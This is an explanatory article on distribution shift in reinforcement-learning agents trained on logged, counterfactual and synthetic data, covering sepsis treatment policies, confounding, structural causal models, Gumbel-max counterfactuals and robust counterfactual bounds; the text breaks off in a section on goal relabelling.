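# Distribution shift in reinforcement-learning agents trained on counterfactual and synthetic data

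## Learning from recorded and from generated experience

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to make sequences of decisions from the rewards they bring. Learning by trial and error usually takes many attempts. When attempts on the real system would be slow, expensive or dangerous, developers instead train the agent on a fixed record of past decisions. Many now add experience that never happened, either altered copies of recorded events or sequences sampled from a model of the environment. The agent then learns from one set of situations and acts in another. This difference, called distribution shift, can cause an agent that scores well in training to choose badly in use.

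Treating sepsis, a condition in which an infection makes the organs fail, is a typical case. Doctors in intensive care decide every few hours how much intravenous fluid to give a patient, and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. *medDreamer* (Xu, Perera and colleagues, 2025) fitted a model to the hospital records of 21,233 adults with sepsis to predict how a patient's condition changes after a given dose. It then trained a treatment policy in two phases. In the first, the policy learned from stretches of 50 recorded steps, each of which the model continued for 10 imagined steps. In the second, it learned only from imagined courses of illness, 15 steps long, in which the policy chose the doses and the model predicted the patient's response.

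The doctors in the records mostly gave little of either treatment. The trained policy chose a wider range of doses and used moderate vasopressor levels more often. When it recommends a dose that doctors seldom or never gave for a condition in the records, the recommendation rests almost entirely on the model's prediction. Xu and colleagues could not test such recommendations by experiment, because nobody may try out doses on patients to train a program, so they evaluated the policy only on recorded data.

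### States, actions, rewards and values

A similar system illustrates the standard terms. In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) divided 20,092 intensive-care stays into four-hour steps. The *state*, s, is what the agent knows at one step, here 42 clinical variables such as vital signs and laboratory results. The *action*, a, is what the agent does, here one of 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. The *reward*, r, is a number that scores the step. The researchers computed it from changes in an organ-failure score and in blood lactate, and added a bonus at the end if the patient survived or a penalty if the patient died.

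A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or a probability for every action. The doctors' practice is also a policy, called the *behaviour policy* because it produced the *logged data*, the fixed record of states, actions, rewards and next states. The *support* of these data is the set of state-action pairs that occur in them with non-zero probability. Even a large record covers few of the possible courses of treatment. The stays in Wu and colleagues' data span up to 72 hours, or 18 decisions, and with 25 options at each decision there are about 10²⁵ possible courses.

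Treatment aims to improve the whole course of the illness, not only the next four hours, so the agent has to add up rewards over time. It weights them by a *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and as 0.84 after 17. With γ at 0, the agent would count only the immediate reward.

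The *value function*, Q(s, a), is an estimate of the total discounted reward that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and keeps to its policy afterwards. An agent with accurate values has an easy task, because it only has to pick the action with the highest Q. The difficulty lies in getting them. Q-learning, one of the oldest methods and still a common one, starts from arbitrary guesses and corrects them one observed step at a time with the *Bellman update*:

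Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old value. Here s′ is the state that followed, a′ is any action available there, and "max" is the highest value among those actions. The step size, η, sets how far one observation moves the estimate. Suppose the current estimate is 5, the reward is −1, the best value in the next state is 8, γ is 0.99 and η is 0.1. The target is then −1 + 0.99 × 8 = 6.92. This is 1.92 above the current estimate, so the estimate rises by a tenth of that difference, to 5.192.

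Only the reward in that target is observed. The 8 is an estimate, and training one estimate towards another is called *bootstrapping*. It lets a late outcome, such as a death on the third day, affect the estimated values of earlier decisions, one step at a time. Errors spread backwards in the same way. The maximum covers every action in the next state, including actions missing from the logged data, so the target can contain an *extrapolation error*, which is an error in a value that no data constrained.

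An agent can keep its values in a table when there are only a handful of states, but 42 clinical variables produce too many states for that. Developers instead use *function approximation*, which replaces the table with a function, nearly always a neural network, whose parameters they adjust until its outputs fit the data. This lets the agent apply what happened to one patient to similar patients. But the network also returns a value for every possible pair of state and action, and the value doesn't show whether it is based on many patients or none.

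### Online, off-policy and offline learning

How an agent gets its data largely determines what happens to such errors. In *online* learning, the current policy acts in the real environment and learns from the data it has just collected. *Off-policy* learning also uses experience from other policies, typically a store of everything earlier versions of the agent did, which the newest version keeps adding to. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines *offline* learning as training on a dataset that is collected once, under a behaviour policy that may be unknown, and does not change during training. The agent acts in the real environment only after training.

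Any off-policy algorithm can be run offline by filling its replay buffer with logged data and collecting no new trials, but it often performs badly. An online agent that overestimates an action's value will sooner or later try it, receive a poor reward and lower its estimate. An offline agent can't try the action, so the error remains and bootstrapping spreads it to the value estimates of earlier states. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the classical form of the problem doesn't allow for later correction either, because it treats the trained policy as final.

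Both sepsis systems learn offline, even when they use simulated patients. A policy that trains on a model can try actions of its own, but the developers fitted that model to the same records, so this training adds no new observations of real patients.

### Why developers generate data

*Generated data* are training experience that did not happen, and they come in two forms. *Counterfactual data* are produced by changing one aspect of a recorded event and working out the outcome as if everything else had stayed the same. *Synthetic data* are samples from a model and are not tied to any particular event. The model is often a *learned simulator*, which predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. Most papers call these simulators world models, and *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field. A *rollout* is the experience produced by running a policy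 for a number of steps, either in a simulator or in the real environment.

The usual reasons for training agents on recorded or generated experience are the cost and danger of live interaction. A robot needs hours of supervised operation for each skill, and a half-trained driving policy can kill someone. Rare events are another reason, because collecting more ordinary data captures few of them. *FaST* (Campa, Das and Das, 2026) describes the logs in robotics and driving as small, expensive and heavily skewed towards routine behaviour. Logs often contain the least data on the events developers most need to know about, and *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives near-failures on the road and rare economic events as examples.

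Wu and colleagues give a further motive for generating experience in medicine. They argue that a policy learned directly from records mostly learns which doses clinicians tended to give in which states, and has little basis for comparing these with doses they tended to avoid. Scarce data is another motive. *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that generates bridging segments between the treatment histories of different patients. The method still brought substantial gains with only 1,024 training episodes, 1/128 of the number in the full setting. Sparse records offer few natural points at which one history could continue into another, and the generated segments add such points.

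### Three mismatches

Distribution shift takes several forms. The most common in this work is *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the correct output for each input stays the same. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) calls it the most common form in practice for robots. A medical model that learned the effect of vasopressors mainly from low doses faces covariate shift when it has to predict the effects of high doses chosen by a new policy, although the drugs' effect at any given dose has not changed. An input that is far from a model's training data, or absent from it, is *out of distribution* for that model.

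Training an agent on both recorded and generated experience involves three distributions besides the agent's own: those of the logged data, the generated data and the real world. Mismatches among them can arise in three places and have different remedies.

**The policy mismatch** is between the logged data and the new policy. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that it follows from the aim of improving on the behaviour policy. A policy can only improve by acting differently, and different actions lead to different states. Levine and colleagues use an earlier result on imitation to show how quickly mistakes can accumulate. If an agent learns to copy the best action in each recorded state, and errs with probability ε on similar states, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes over H steps grows with H²ε. This is because a single mistake can take the agent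 into a state unlike any in its data, where it may keep erring for all the remaining steps. If the agent can visit states under its own policy and learn the best actions there, the bound grows only with Hε. For the 18 decisions of a sepsis case and an error rate of 1%, those terms are 3.24 and 0.18 mistakes.

**The generation mismatch** is the difference between the logged data and the generated data. It can arise even if every generated event is physically correct. Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, consider a robot with two arms. While the arms are too far apart to touch, one can combine the left arm's movement from one recorded moment with the right arm's from another, and the result is something the robot could really have done. A thousand such moments yield up to a million combinations. The agent then trains mostly on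 pairings that never occurred, in proportions that no behaviour policy produced. Pitis and colleagues note this change in distribution and expect off-policy agents to cope with it in most cases.

Sometimes this mismatch is deliberate. A generator that copies the log also copies its mediocre decisions, so Campa and colleagues drew ten candidate actions for every generated state and kept the one with the highest estimated value. On benchmark datasets of mediocre behaviour by simulated robots, agents trained on the resulting data outperformed agents trained on the real data in 11 of 12 settings. The method failed on datasets that also included expert behaviour. Campa and colleagues attribute this failure to the value estimates, which came from the same logged data.

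**The reality mismatch** occurs when generated events differ from what would happen in the real world. Bhamidipaty and colleagues illustrate it with a maze. The real route to the goal takes seven steps, but the learned simulator has a faulty transition at one wall, and a rollout that passes through the wall reaches the goal in three. A policy that maximises reward in the simulator will use such a fault, which is called *model exploitation*. Errors in patient simulators are harder to spot than this one. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical world models in healthcare*, warn that better generative models also make it easier to produce courses of illness that look plausible but are clinically invalid.

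Reducing one mismatch can enlarge another, so choosing a method is largely a matter of choosing where to accept error. Perfect copies of the logged data would remove the generation mismatch but leave the policy mismatch unchanged. Developers can instead generate data for the states and actions that the new policy favours. This gives the agent the training examples it lacked, but the generator's output is most likely to be false there because it has few records to learn from.

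### Three kinds of question

Whether a generated event is true depends on the claim it represents, and claims of different strength, such as those about an aspirin's effect on a headache, need different evidence.

Suppose someone hears that a colleague took an aspirin an hour ago and wonders whether she still has a headache. Answering this means making a prediction from an observation, and experience with other colleagues is enough to make it. She may well still have one, because people with bad headaches are the ones who take aspirin.

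The colleague herself wants to know whether taking the tablet will help, which is a question about the effect of an action. The same experience could mislead her because the severity of a headache influences both who takes a tablet and who is still in pain an hour later. This is called *confounding*. A trial that handed out tablets at random would give a sound answer.

Suppose someone takes aspirin and her headache goes away. Whether it would have gone away without the aspirin is a counterfactual question about a single past case, and a randomized trial cannot answer it because nobody can rerun her afternoon without the aspirin. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, ranks counterfactual questions above questions about interventions, which in turn rank above questions about association. He argues that evidence sufficient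 to answer questions at one level is not enough for the level above, no matter how much of it there is. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) uses the same ranking and the same aspirin example.

Training a policy requires knowing the effects of actions, but a hospital record consists of observations. Counterfactual data are meant to show something more specific, which is what would have happened to a particular patient on a particular day under a different treatment. Researchers do not always distinguish these. Levine and colleagues use "counterfactual" for any question about what would happen under a course of action missing from the data, though in Pearl's hierarchy most such questions are about the effects of actions. Fan and colleagues argue that forecasting an illness, simulating a treatment and comparing alternatives for one patient are separate abilities, and that success at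 one is not evidence of another. They also found little medical evidence. Of the 1,455 publication records they screened, 14 studies met their strict definition of a medical world model, and most work in the field is retrospective, limited to one task or preclinical.

The work of training such an agent, or of judging one that somebody else has trained, runs in this order:

1. Find out which questions the logged data can answer, and for which states and actions.
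2. Choose how to generate further data, and check them against the record.
3. Train the value function, and guard against its errors on actions the data do not cover.
4. Decide how many steps a rollout in the learned simulator may run.
5. Measure how uncertain the learner is.
6. Use that uncertainty to limit what the agent learns.
7. Test the agent before deployment, and limit the harm it can do afterwards.

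## What logged data can and cannot say about actions not taken

A log records the actions taken and what followed them. A new policy will take other actions, so its developer has to infer what would have followed those. If the people who chose the recorded actions had reasons that the log omits, even the estimated average effect of an action can be wrong. Correct averages still don't determine what would have happened in a particular recorded case, which is what a counterfactual training example is meant to show.

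### Hidden reasons for an action

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the first failure with a game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens that box. Researchers record each choice and its result, but not the arrangement of the boxes, and fit a model to the record.

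Write θ for the number of the box that holds the prize and A for the box opened. When the model watches the expert open box 1, it should predict the prize with certainty, because the expert would not have opened that box otherwise. This calculation is called *conditioning* on the action:

P(prize | A = 1) = Σ P(prize | θ, A = 1) · P(θ | A = 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

The sum runs over both arrangements. Suppose the model has to choose a box itself. It has no information about the arrangement, so it picks one with equal probability, say box 1. If it then applies the same formula to its own choice, it again predicts the prize with probability 1, as it would have for box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*, because the model treats its own guess as evidence about where the prize is.

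The right answer is 1/2. To get it, the model must treat its action as an *intervention*, written do(A = 1), which means that the choice did not depend on the arrangement:

P(prize | do(A = 1)) = Σ P(prize | θ, A = 1) · P(θ) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

Conditioning and intervening differ only in how they weight the arrangements. Conditioning uses P(θ | A = 1), their probabilities given the expert's choice, while intervening uses P(θ), their probabilities before anyone chose. The arrangement is a confounder, like the severity of the headache in the aspirin example.

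A value function fitted to this log would contain the same error. If the prize is worth +1 and the frog −1, every recorded opening of either box earned +1, so Q is +1 for both boxes, but an agent that cannot see the arrangement will earn 0 on average.

More of the same data would not help, and a developer cannot tell from the log alone which formula applies. If a host put the prize in whichever box the player opened, the log would look exactly the same, but a random guess would win every time. To choose between the formulas, the developer has to know whether the prize's placement influenced the player's choice or the other way around.

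Ortega and colleagues also tried a longer game, a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The researchers let a model of this expert play 20 rounds without telling it which arm was best. When the model conditioned on its own pulls, it settled on a wrong arm in two of three runs. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it ended up pulling mostly the best arm in all three.

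Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The best arm loses 25% of the time and the others 75%, so this loss should divide the odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any other arm, by three. But the expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one. A model that treats its own pull as the expert's therefore also multiplies the odds by six, so they double after a loss.

### Correcting the error with an expert or with real outcomes

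A model can learn the intervening formula if an expert takes part in training. Ortega and colleagues use different error signals for observations and actions. For observations, they use *factual teaching*, in which the model predicts what the environment will do next and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. For actions, they use *counterfactual teaching*, in which the model assigns a probability to each action the expert might take and draws its own action from those probabilities. The expert, who can see the hidden variable, then reveals the ideal action, and the penalty depends on the probability the model gave to that action. The teaching is called counterfactual because the model may not have taken the ideal action. The episode continues from the model's own action, so in the box game the model would find the frog half the time and would learn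 to predict the prize with probability 1/2.

DAgger, an older imitation method, also has an expert label situations the learner has reached. It was designed to reduce errors from covariate shift, and its advantage fades as the learner gets better at predicting the expert's actions. Ortega and colleagues point out that a hidden variable makes the expert's labels necessary no matter how expressive the model is or how much data it has.

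A log cannot supply these labels. Suppose the recorded expert opened box 1 and the model in training draws box 2. The episode does not show what was in box 2. Another episode in which the expert opened box 2 does not help, because that expert may have opened it in response to a different arrangement. This is true even if the log contains every possible sequence of actions and results. Ortega and colleagues left imitation from such logs as an open problem and concluded that it requires assumptions about the hidden variable.

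Another remedy is to let the model act and then train it on what happened. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a simulated padlock that has 15 switches. The first ten digits of its code were the same in every game and the last five were random. The training data came from experts who knew the whole code, so a model trained on it learned that the lock opens once somebody has set the last switches. The paper compared the model's predicted probability that the lock would open with the true one, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree. The divergence was 1.3863 after training on the experts' games and 0.1773 after further training on the model's own games, with failures labelled as such.

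The extra training barely raised the model's success rate at opening the lock, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because practice cannot reveal a random code. It did improve the model's prediction of its own success. The expert data were still useful, since a model trained only on random play succeeded 0.05% of the time.

The outcomes in this experiment came from the real game. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's own text enters its training corpus unmarked, retraining will only confirm the model's errors. A learned simulator doesn't solve the problem either if developers fitted it to a confounded log. A simulator of the box game that predicts results from choices alone would return the prize every time, so an agent would never encounter a frog however long it practised.

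The skill of the recorded players can act as a hidden variable too. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, only a third of the winners began with a diamond, because most players who start that way choose a heart later and lose. A model that imitates these winners will therefore usually open with a heart, even though it would always win after opening with a diamond, because it would choose diamonds on the remaining turns. They prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own successful games leads to optimal play in the limit, if the initial policy gives every action some probability.

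Confounding disappears when the log includes the hidden variable, because conditioning and intervening then give the same prediction. It has little effect when the observations nearly reveal the variable, as they would if the frog croaked. It also does not arise if the behaviour policy chose actions without using the variable, such as at random. A developer can often confirm this when a program produced the log, because the program's inputs are known. It is much harder to confirm when doctors chose the actions, because a doctor who orders a high dose of vasopressor may have noticed something at the bedside that none of the 42 variables in Wu and colleagues' records captures.

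### What robustness requires

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent without any causal knowledge cannot cope with a large enough range of new conditions, however varied its training data. The agent in the proof makes one decision from partial observations of its environment and receives a utility. A shift changes one variable in the environment, for example by fixing it at a value or adding a constant to it, and the agent knows which shift has occurred. *Regret* is how far the agent's expected utility falls short of the best achievable.

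Richens and Everitt show that if the agent has zero regret under all such shifts and all random mixtures of them, one can use its decisions alone to reconstruct the causal model of every variable that influences the utility. This model includes which variables cause which and with what probabilities. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction has errors that grow in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causal links. Conversely, a good approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions under these shifts.

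The proof applies one shift with probability p and another the rest of the time, and raises p until the agent switches to a different decision. At that point the two decisions have equal expected utility, which gives an equation for the unknown probabilities. Enough such equations determine the whole causal model. "Learning a causal model" here means that the agent's decisions across all the shifts contain the same information as the model. The theorem does not imply that the agent has a separate component that stores the model.

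The result depends on several assumptions:

- The decision does not affect the variables that determine the utility. Sorting patients by risk qualifies, but treating them does not.
- The best decision depends on how the environment's variables are distributed. Otherwise one fixed rule would suffice and the agent would have nothing to adapt to.
- The shifts cover every variable in the environment, and these variables include all common causes.
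- The environment is not one of a few finely tuned exceptions, such as one in which a variable changes the spread of the utility but never its average.

The requirement about decisions excludes most reinforcement learning, in which actions change the next state. Richens and Everitt expect the theorems to extend to such tasks, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs, but they do not prove this. The theorems also require robustness to every shift, which is a very strict condition. An agent that has to handle only a few kinds of change may need only part of the causal model.

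The theorem limits what any training method can extract from a log. Suppose a disease causes a symptom, and a log records how often the two occur together. The same frequencies could arise if the symptom caused the disease. An agent that makes good decisions under shifts in either variable must distinguish these two cases, so its training has to include something beyond the frequencies, such as data from a changed environment or an assumption about the causal direction. Samples from a model fitted to the same frequencies do not add the missing information.

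### Working out what would have happened in one case

Suppose now that nothing is confounded and the average effect of every action is known. To say what would have happened to one recorded patient under another treatment, a developer still needs a *structural causal model*. This is a set of equations, each of which fixes one variable from its direct causes and a noise term, together with a probability distribution for the noise. For an agent's environment the central equation is

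s′ = f(s, a, u)

where s′ is the next state and u stands for everything else that influenced it at that moment. Once u is fixed, nothing is left to chance. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual-Based Data Augmentation*, follow a procedure from Pearl that has three steps:

1. *Abduction*: use the recorded event to work out the noise.
2. *Action*: replace the recorded action with the alternative.
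3. *Prediction*: compute the outcome with the alternative action and the same noise.

Suppose a patient's next blood pressure is 50 plus 8 for each unit of a drug, plus noise that averages zero. If a patient received one unit and had a pressure of 63, abduction gives a noise value of 63 − 58 = 5. With two units and the same noise, the pressure would have been 50 + 16 + 5 = 71. An ordinary learned simulator would draw new noise and predict 66 on average, which is right for patients in general but leaves out this patient's extra 5 points. The survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this as the main difference between counterfactual inference and standard simulators, because the simulators do not represent the noise as a separate variable. Recombining recorded movements, as Pitis and colleagues did with the two robot arms, avoids estimating the noise because each half of the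 new event really happened.

### Two treatments that each cure half of patients

Abduction was easy in the blood pressure example because the equation was known, but developers rarely know the equation. Suppose a very large randomized trial has established that treatments A and B each cure half of all patients. A patient received A and was not cured. Would B have cured this patient?

The same patients may respond to both treatments, for instance because half of all patients are too ill for either to work. Then the probability that B would have worked is 0. Or the patients may carry one of two strains of a bacterium in equal numbers, with A killing one strain and B the other, in which case the probability is 1. If the responses are independent, it is 1/2. Each treatment cures half of patients in all three cases, so all three fit the trial perfectly. A larger trial wouldn't help, because each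 patient receives only one of the treatments. Statisticians say that the counterfactual is *not identifiable*.

The same ambiguity affects the patients whom A did cure, but in the opposite direction:

| Causal model | Chance that B cures, after A failed | Chance that B cures, after A cured | Average over all patients given A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same patients respond to both | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Each patient responds to exactly one | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
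| Responses are independent | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The averages agree for a general reason. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, prove it for whole sequences of decisions:

expected reward of the new policy = average over logged sequences τ of E[ R(τ_new(u)) | τ ]

Here τ_new(u) is the sequence the new policy would have produced with noise u, R is its total reward, and E[ … | τ ] is the average over the noise values compatible with the logged sequence τ. Conditioning on a logged sequence makes some noise values more probable and others less. These adjustments cancel when averaged over all sequences in the proportions in which the behaviour policy produces them, leaving the original noise distribution. The average counterfactual reward therefore equals the new policy's expected reward.

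This cancellation requires all the logged cases. A developer who wants to teach an agent to rescue patients might generate counterfactuals only from failures. In a hypothetical log, treatment A cured 500 of 1,000 patients and treatment B cured 250 of 500. The developer adds a counterfactual record under B for each of A's 500 failures. If the causal model assumes that the same patients respond to both treatments, B's cure rate in the data falls to 250 in 1,000, or 25%. If it assumes that each patient responds to exactly one, the rate rises to 750 in 1,000, or 75%. An agent trained on these data will prefer A under the first assumption and B under the second, although the treatments are equally good. If the developer had generated a counterfactual for every patient who received A, B's cure rate would have stayed at 50% under either assumption.

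The choice of causal model therefore matters when developers select or weight cases by something that happened after the action, such as when they generate only from failures or keep only the counterfactuals that turn out better than the recorded event. Selecting by something known before the action, such as a patient's age or initial state, does no harm. The choice also matters when the question is about a single case, as when a hospital asks whether a different dose would have saved a particular patient. It doesn't matter if the generated data cover all the logged cases in their natural proportions and the agent learns only average values from them.

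This assumes the causal model reproduces the correct average effect of B. If unrecorded factors influenced both the doctors' choice of treatment and the outcome, or if doctors never gave B to such patients, averaging over all the cases will give the wrong effect.

### Assumptions that give a single answer

When the single case does matter, developers usually adopt an assumption that selects one causal model. With more than two possible outcomes, some of the causal models that fit the data are hard to believe. In an example from Oberst and Sontag, the action taken leads to four outcomes with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and the alternative leads to them with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The second outcome occurred. One model that fits these probabilities implies that the alternative would have led to the third outcome instead, although the third outcome is less likely under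 the alternative and the second is equally likely under both actions.

To exclude such answers, Oberst and Sontag propose *counterfactual stability*. Under this condition, the outcome can change from the observed one to another only if the alternative action multiplies the other outcome's probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. A factor below 1 means the probability falls. In the example, the factor is 0.83 for the third outcome and 1 for the second, which was the one observed, so the condition rules out a change to the third.

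The *Gumbel-max model* satisfies this condition. It gives every possible outcome i its own noise value, gᵢ, drawn from a bell-like but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution. The outcome that occurs is the one with the largest value of

log pᵢ + gᵢ

where pᵢ is the outcome's probability under the chosen action. Over many draws each outcome occurs with exactly its probability pᵢ, so the model can reproduce any set of outcome probabilities. To generate a counterfactual, one draws noise values that are compatible with the recorded outcome, keeps them, replaces the probabilities with those of the alternative action and looks for the largest value again.

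Suppose that under the treatment given, a patient recovers with probability 0.2, stays ill with probability 0.5 and dies with probability 0.3. Under the alternative, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The patient was observed to stay ill. The Gumbel-max model rules out death under the alternative for this patient, because the alternative multiplies the probability of death by 0.67 and that of staying ill by 0.8, which is a smaller reduction. The model gives a probability of about 0.23 that the patient would have recovered and 0.77 that they would have stayed ill.

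No data can confirm these numbers, because other causal models fit the data equally well. Stability is also an assumption about the world that can be false. Because treatments A and B have the same cure rate, every factor is 1, and stability implies that B would never have cured a patient whom A failed. This is reasonable if the severity of the illness decides who recovers, but false if the two treatments kill different bacteria. Oberst and Sontag say that data cannot test the assumption, and they intended the method mainly for picking out individual histories for doctors to review.

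Lu and colleagues prove that the counterfactual for a continuous outcome is identifiable under two conditions. The noise must be independent of the state and the action. And for any given state and action, the next state must be a smooth and strictly monotonic function of the noise, meaning that it always rises or always falls as the noise increases. A patient's rank among similar patients is then the same under each treatment. If a patient's blood pressure after a low dose was higher than that of 90% of similar patients, it would also have been higher than that of 90% of them after a high dose. The log contains the distribution of pressures after each dose, so the developer can find the patient's counterfactual pressure without knowing the function or the distribution of the noise.

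The proof also assumes that the noise moves the outcome in the same direction under every action. If the noise raised blood pressure under one drug and lowered it under another, a patient at the 90th percentile under the first would be at the 10th under the second. Noise that works in the same direction under both drugs can produce the same data. The assumption resolves this ambiguity, which also arose with the two treatments.

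Lu and colleagues state that the theorem also covers discrete states, but strict monotonicity is then very restrictive because it requires every noise value to produce a different outcome. With only two outcomes, the noise can have only two values, and the same noise cannot produce cure rates of both 50% and 60%. Ranking outcomes also requires each one to be a single number, but the patient states in their sepsis experiment have 46 variables.

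These gaps harm the method less than one might expect, because Lu and colleagues pick recorded transitions at random and draw the alternative actions uniformly, without selecting by outcome. The average results therefore depend only on the transition probabilities. Lu and colleagues prove that Q-learning on such data converges to the optimal values if those probabilities are correct, there are finitely many states and actions, and the step sizes shrink suitably. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, with 50 to 250 recorded trials, their method earned more reward than six competing methods and than training on the recorded data alone, especially when there were few trials. For sepsis, they could report only higher estimated values, because they did not test the method on patients.

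### Bounds instead of a single answer

A developer who has no reason to prefer one causal model can compute the whole range of answers that the possible models give. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) does this for systems with a finite number of states, where the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The method assumes that these probabilities are known and that there are no hidden confounders, so it does not correct a log like that of the prize-or-frog game.

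With two treatments there are only four types of patient: those whom both would cure, those whom only A would cure, those whom only B would cure and those whom neither would cure. A causal model amounts to a choice of how common each type is. The trial requires that the types cured by A add up to 1/2, and likewise for B, but it leaves the overlap open. The bounds come from making the overlap as large and as small as possible. In larger systems the number of types explodes. Three states and two actions already give 3⁶ = 729, since each of the six state-action pairs can lead to any of three states. Lally and colleagues prove that one can nevertheless calculate the bounds directly. If p is the probability of the observed outcome under the action taken, and p′ is the probability of some outcome under the alternative, the chance that the alternative would have led to that outcome lies between

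max(0, (p′ − (1 − p)) / p) and min(1, p′ / p)

For the patient whom A failed, p and p′ are both 1/2, and the range is 0 to 1. If B cured 90% of patients instead of half, the range would be 0.8 to 1. These bounds are therefore informative when the alternative action has a nearly certain result, but can be useless otherwise.

Very wide bounds quickly compound over several steps, so Lally and colleagues narrow them with two assumptions. The first is counterfactual stability, and the second is *counterfactual monotonicity*, which holds that an observed outcome cannot become less likely in the counterfactual and that an outcome that was possible but did not occur cannot become more likely. For the patient who stayed ill, the chance of recovery under the alternative is between 0 and 0.8 without these assumptions and between 0.2 and 0.4 with them. The Gumbel-max answer of 0.23 is near the bottom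 of the narrower range. A developer can drop either assumption if a domain expert finds it implausible.

Lally and colleagues then searched for the policy with the highest reward under the least favourable probabilities within the bounds. They compared its worst-case reward with that of the policy that was best under a Gumbel-max model, averaged over 100 recorded paths. They tested both policies in two versions of a small grid world, a slippery lake, an aircraft task and a sepsis simulator.

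In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) drop the requirement that the transition probabilities are known. They estimate a confidence interval for each probability from recorded paths, then calculate bounds that hold for every set of probabilities within the intervals and every causal model that satisfies their assumptions. If the intervals contain the true probabilities with 90% confidence, the bounds contain the true counterfactual probabilities with at least 90% confidence. In their experiments, they assumed they knew which transitions are possible. A developer can also infer this from the data by assuming a lower limit on the probability of any possible transition. The table gives the average worst-case reward in both studies. The studies used different recorded paths, so only figures from the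 same study are comparable.

| Environment | Bounds, known probabilities | Gumbel-max, known probabilities | Bounds, estimated from 100,000 paths | Gumbel-max, estimated from 100,000 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, more predictable | 346 | 304 | 283 | 227 |
| Grid world, more random | −81.4 | −230 | −21.9 | −56.6 |
| Frozen Lake | 37.3 | 2.56 | 34.6 | −4.80 |
| Aircraft | −99.0 | −221 | −24.6 | −78.3 |
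| Sepsis | 1,660 | −85.4 | not tested | not tested |

With known probabilities, the policy based on bounds could not have lost this comparison, because it maximises the quantity that the table reports. The size of the gap is more informative. It is small in the predictable grid world, where the bounds had an average width of 0.08, and much larger relative to the rewards in the more random one, where the average width was 0.55. The choice of causal model matters less when the environment is less random, and not at all when transitions are fully deterministic. Caution can also reduce reward. On a sepsis path that ended in catastrophe, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average than the policy based on bounds across the sampled causal models, although its worst result was lower (−9,050 against −7,150).

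When the probabilities were estimated, the policy based on bounds had no such guarantee, but it still came close to the best achievable worst case. That value was 283 in the predictable grid world, −21.1 in the random one, 34.7 on the lake and −11.1 in the aircraft task. The comparison omits the sepsis simulator because the Gumbel-max calculation was too computationally demanding there.

The later study also separates the uncertainty that more data can remove from the uncertainty that it cannot. For each recorded path in the predictable grid world, the researchers calculated bounds on the reward that a better policy would have earned, then averaged those bounds. The policy's true expected reward was 333. The average bounds were 183 and 398 with 10,000 recorded paths, and 241 and 389 with a million. Knowing the probabilities exactly would have narrowed them only to 249 and 387. At a million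 paths, nearly all of the remaining width came from not knowing the causal model, so recording more paths could have narrowed the bounds very little.

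## Choosing how to generate the data

A developer can avoid estimating hidden noise by reusing outcomes that occurred and changing only what didn't influence them. Goal relabelling keeps the physical event and changes only the goal. Swapping keeps the recorded movement of each object but changes which movements occur together. A learned simulator predicts a new outcome for any state and action, so it can cover many more situations, but any of its predictions can be wrong.

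### Relabelling the goal

Suppose a robot tries to push a block to one spot and it ends up at another. The attempt failed, but it also shows how to reach the second spot. *Goal relabelling* makes use of this in agents whose policy and value function take a goal, g, as an extra input. It changes a recorded step as follows:

(s, a, s′, g, r) → (s, a, s′, g′, R(s′, g′))

Here g′ is the new goal and R gives the reward for arriving in s′ when the goal is g′. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) explains that this works because the goal doesn't affect how the environment responds, but the developer has to know R. The most common version, Hindsight Experience Replay, picks a goal that the agent reached later in the same attempt, which guarantees some successful examples.

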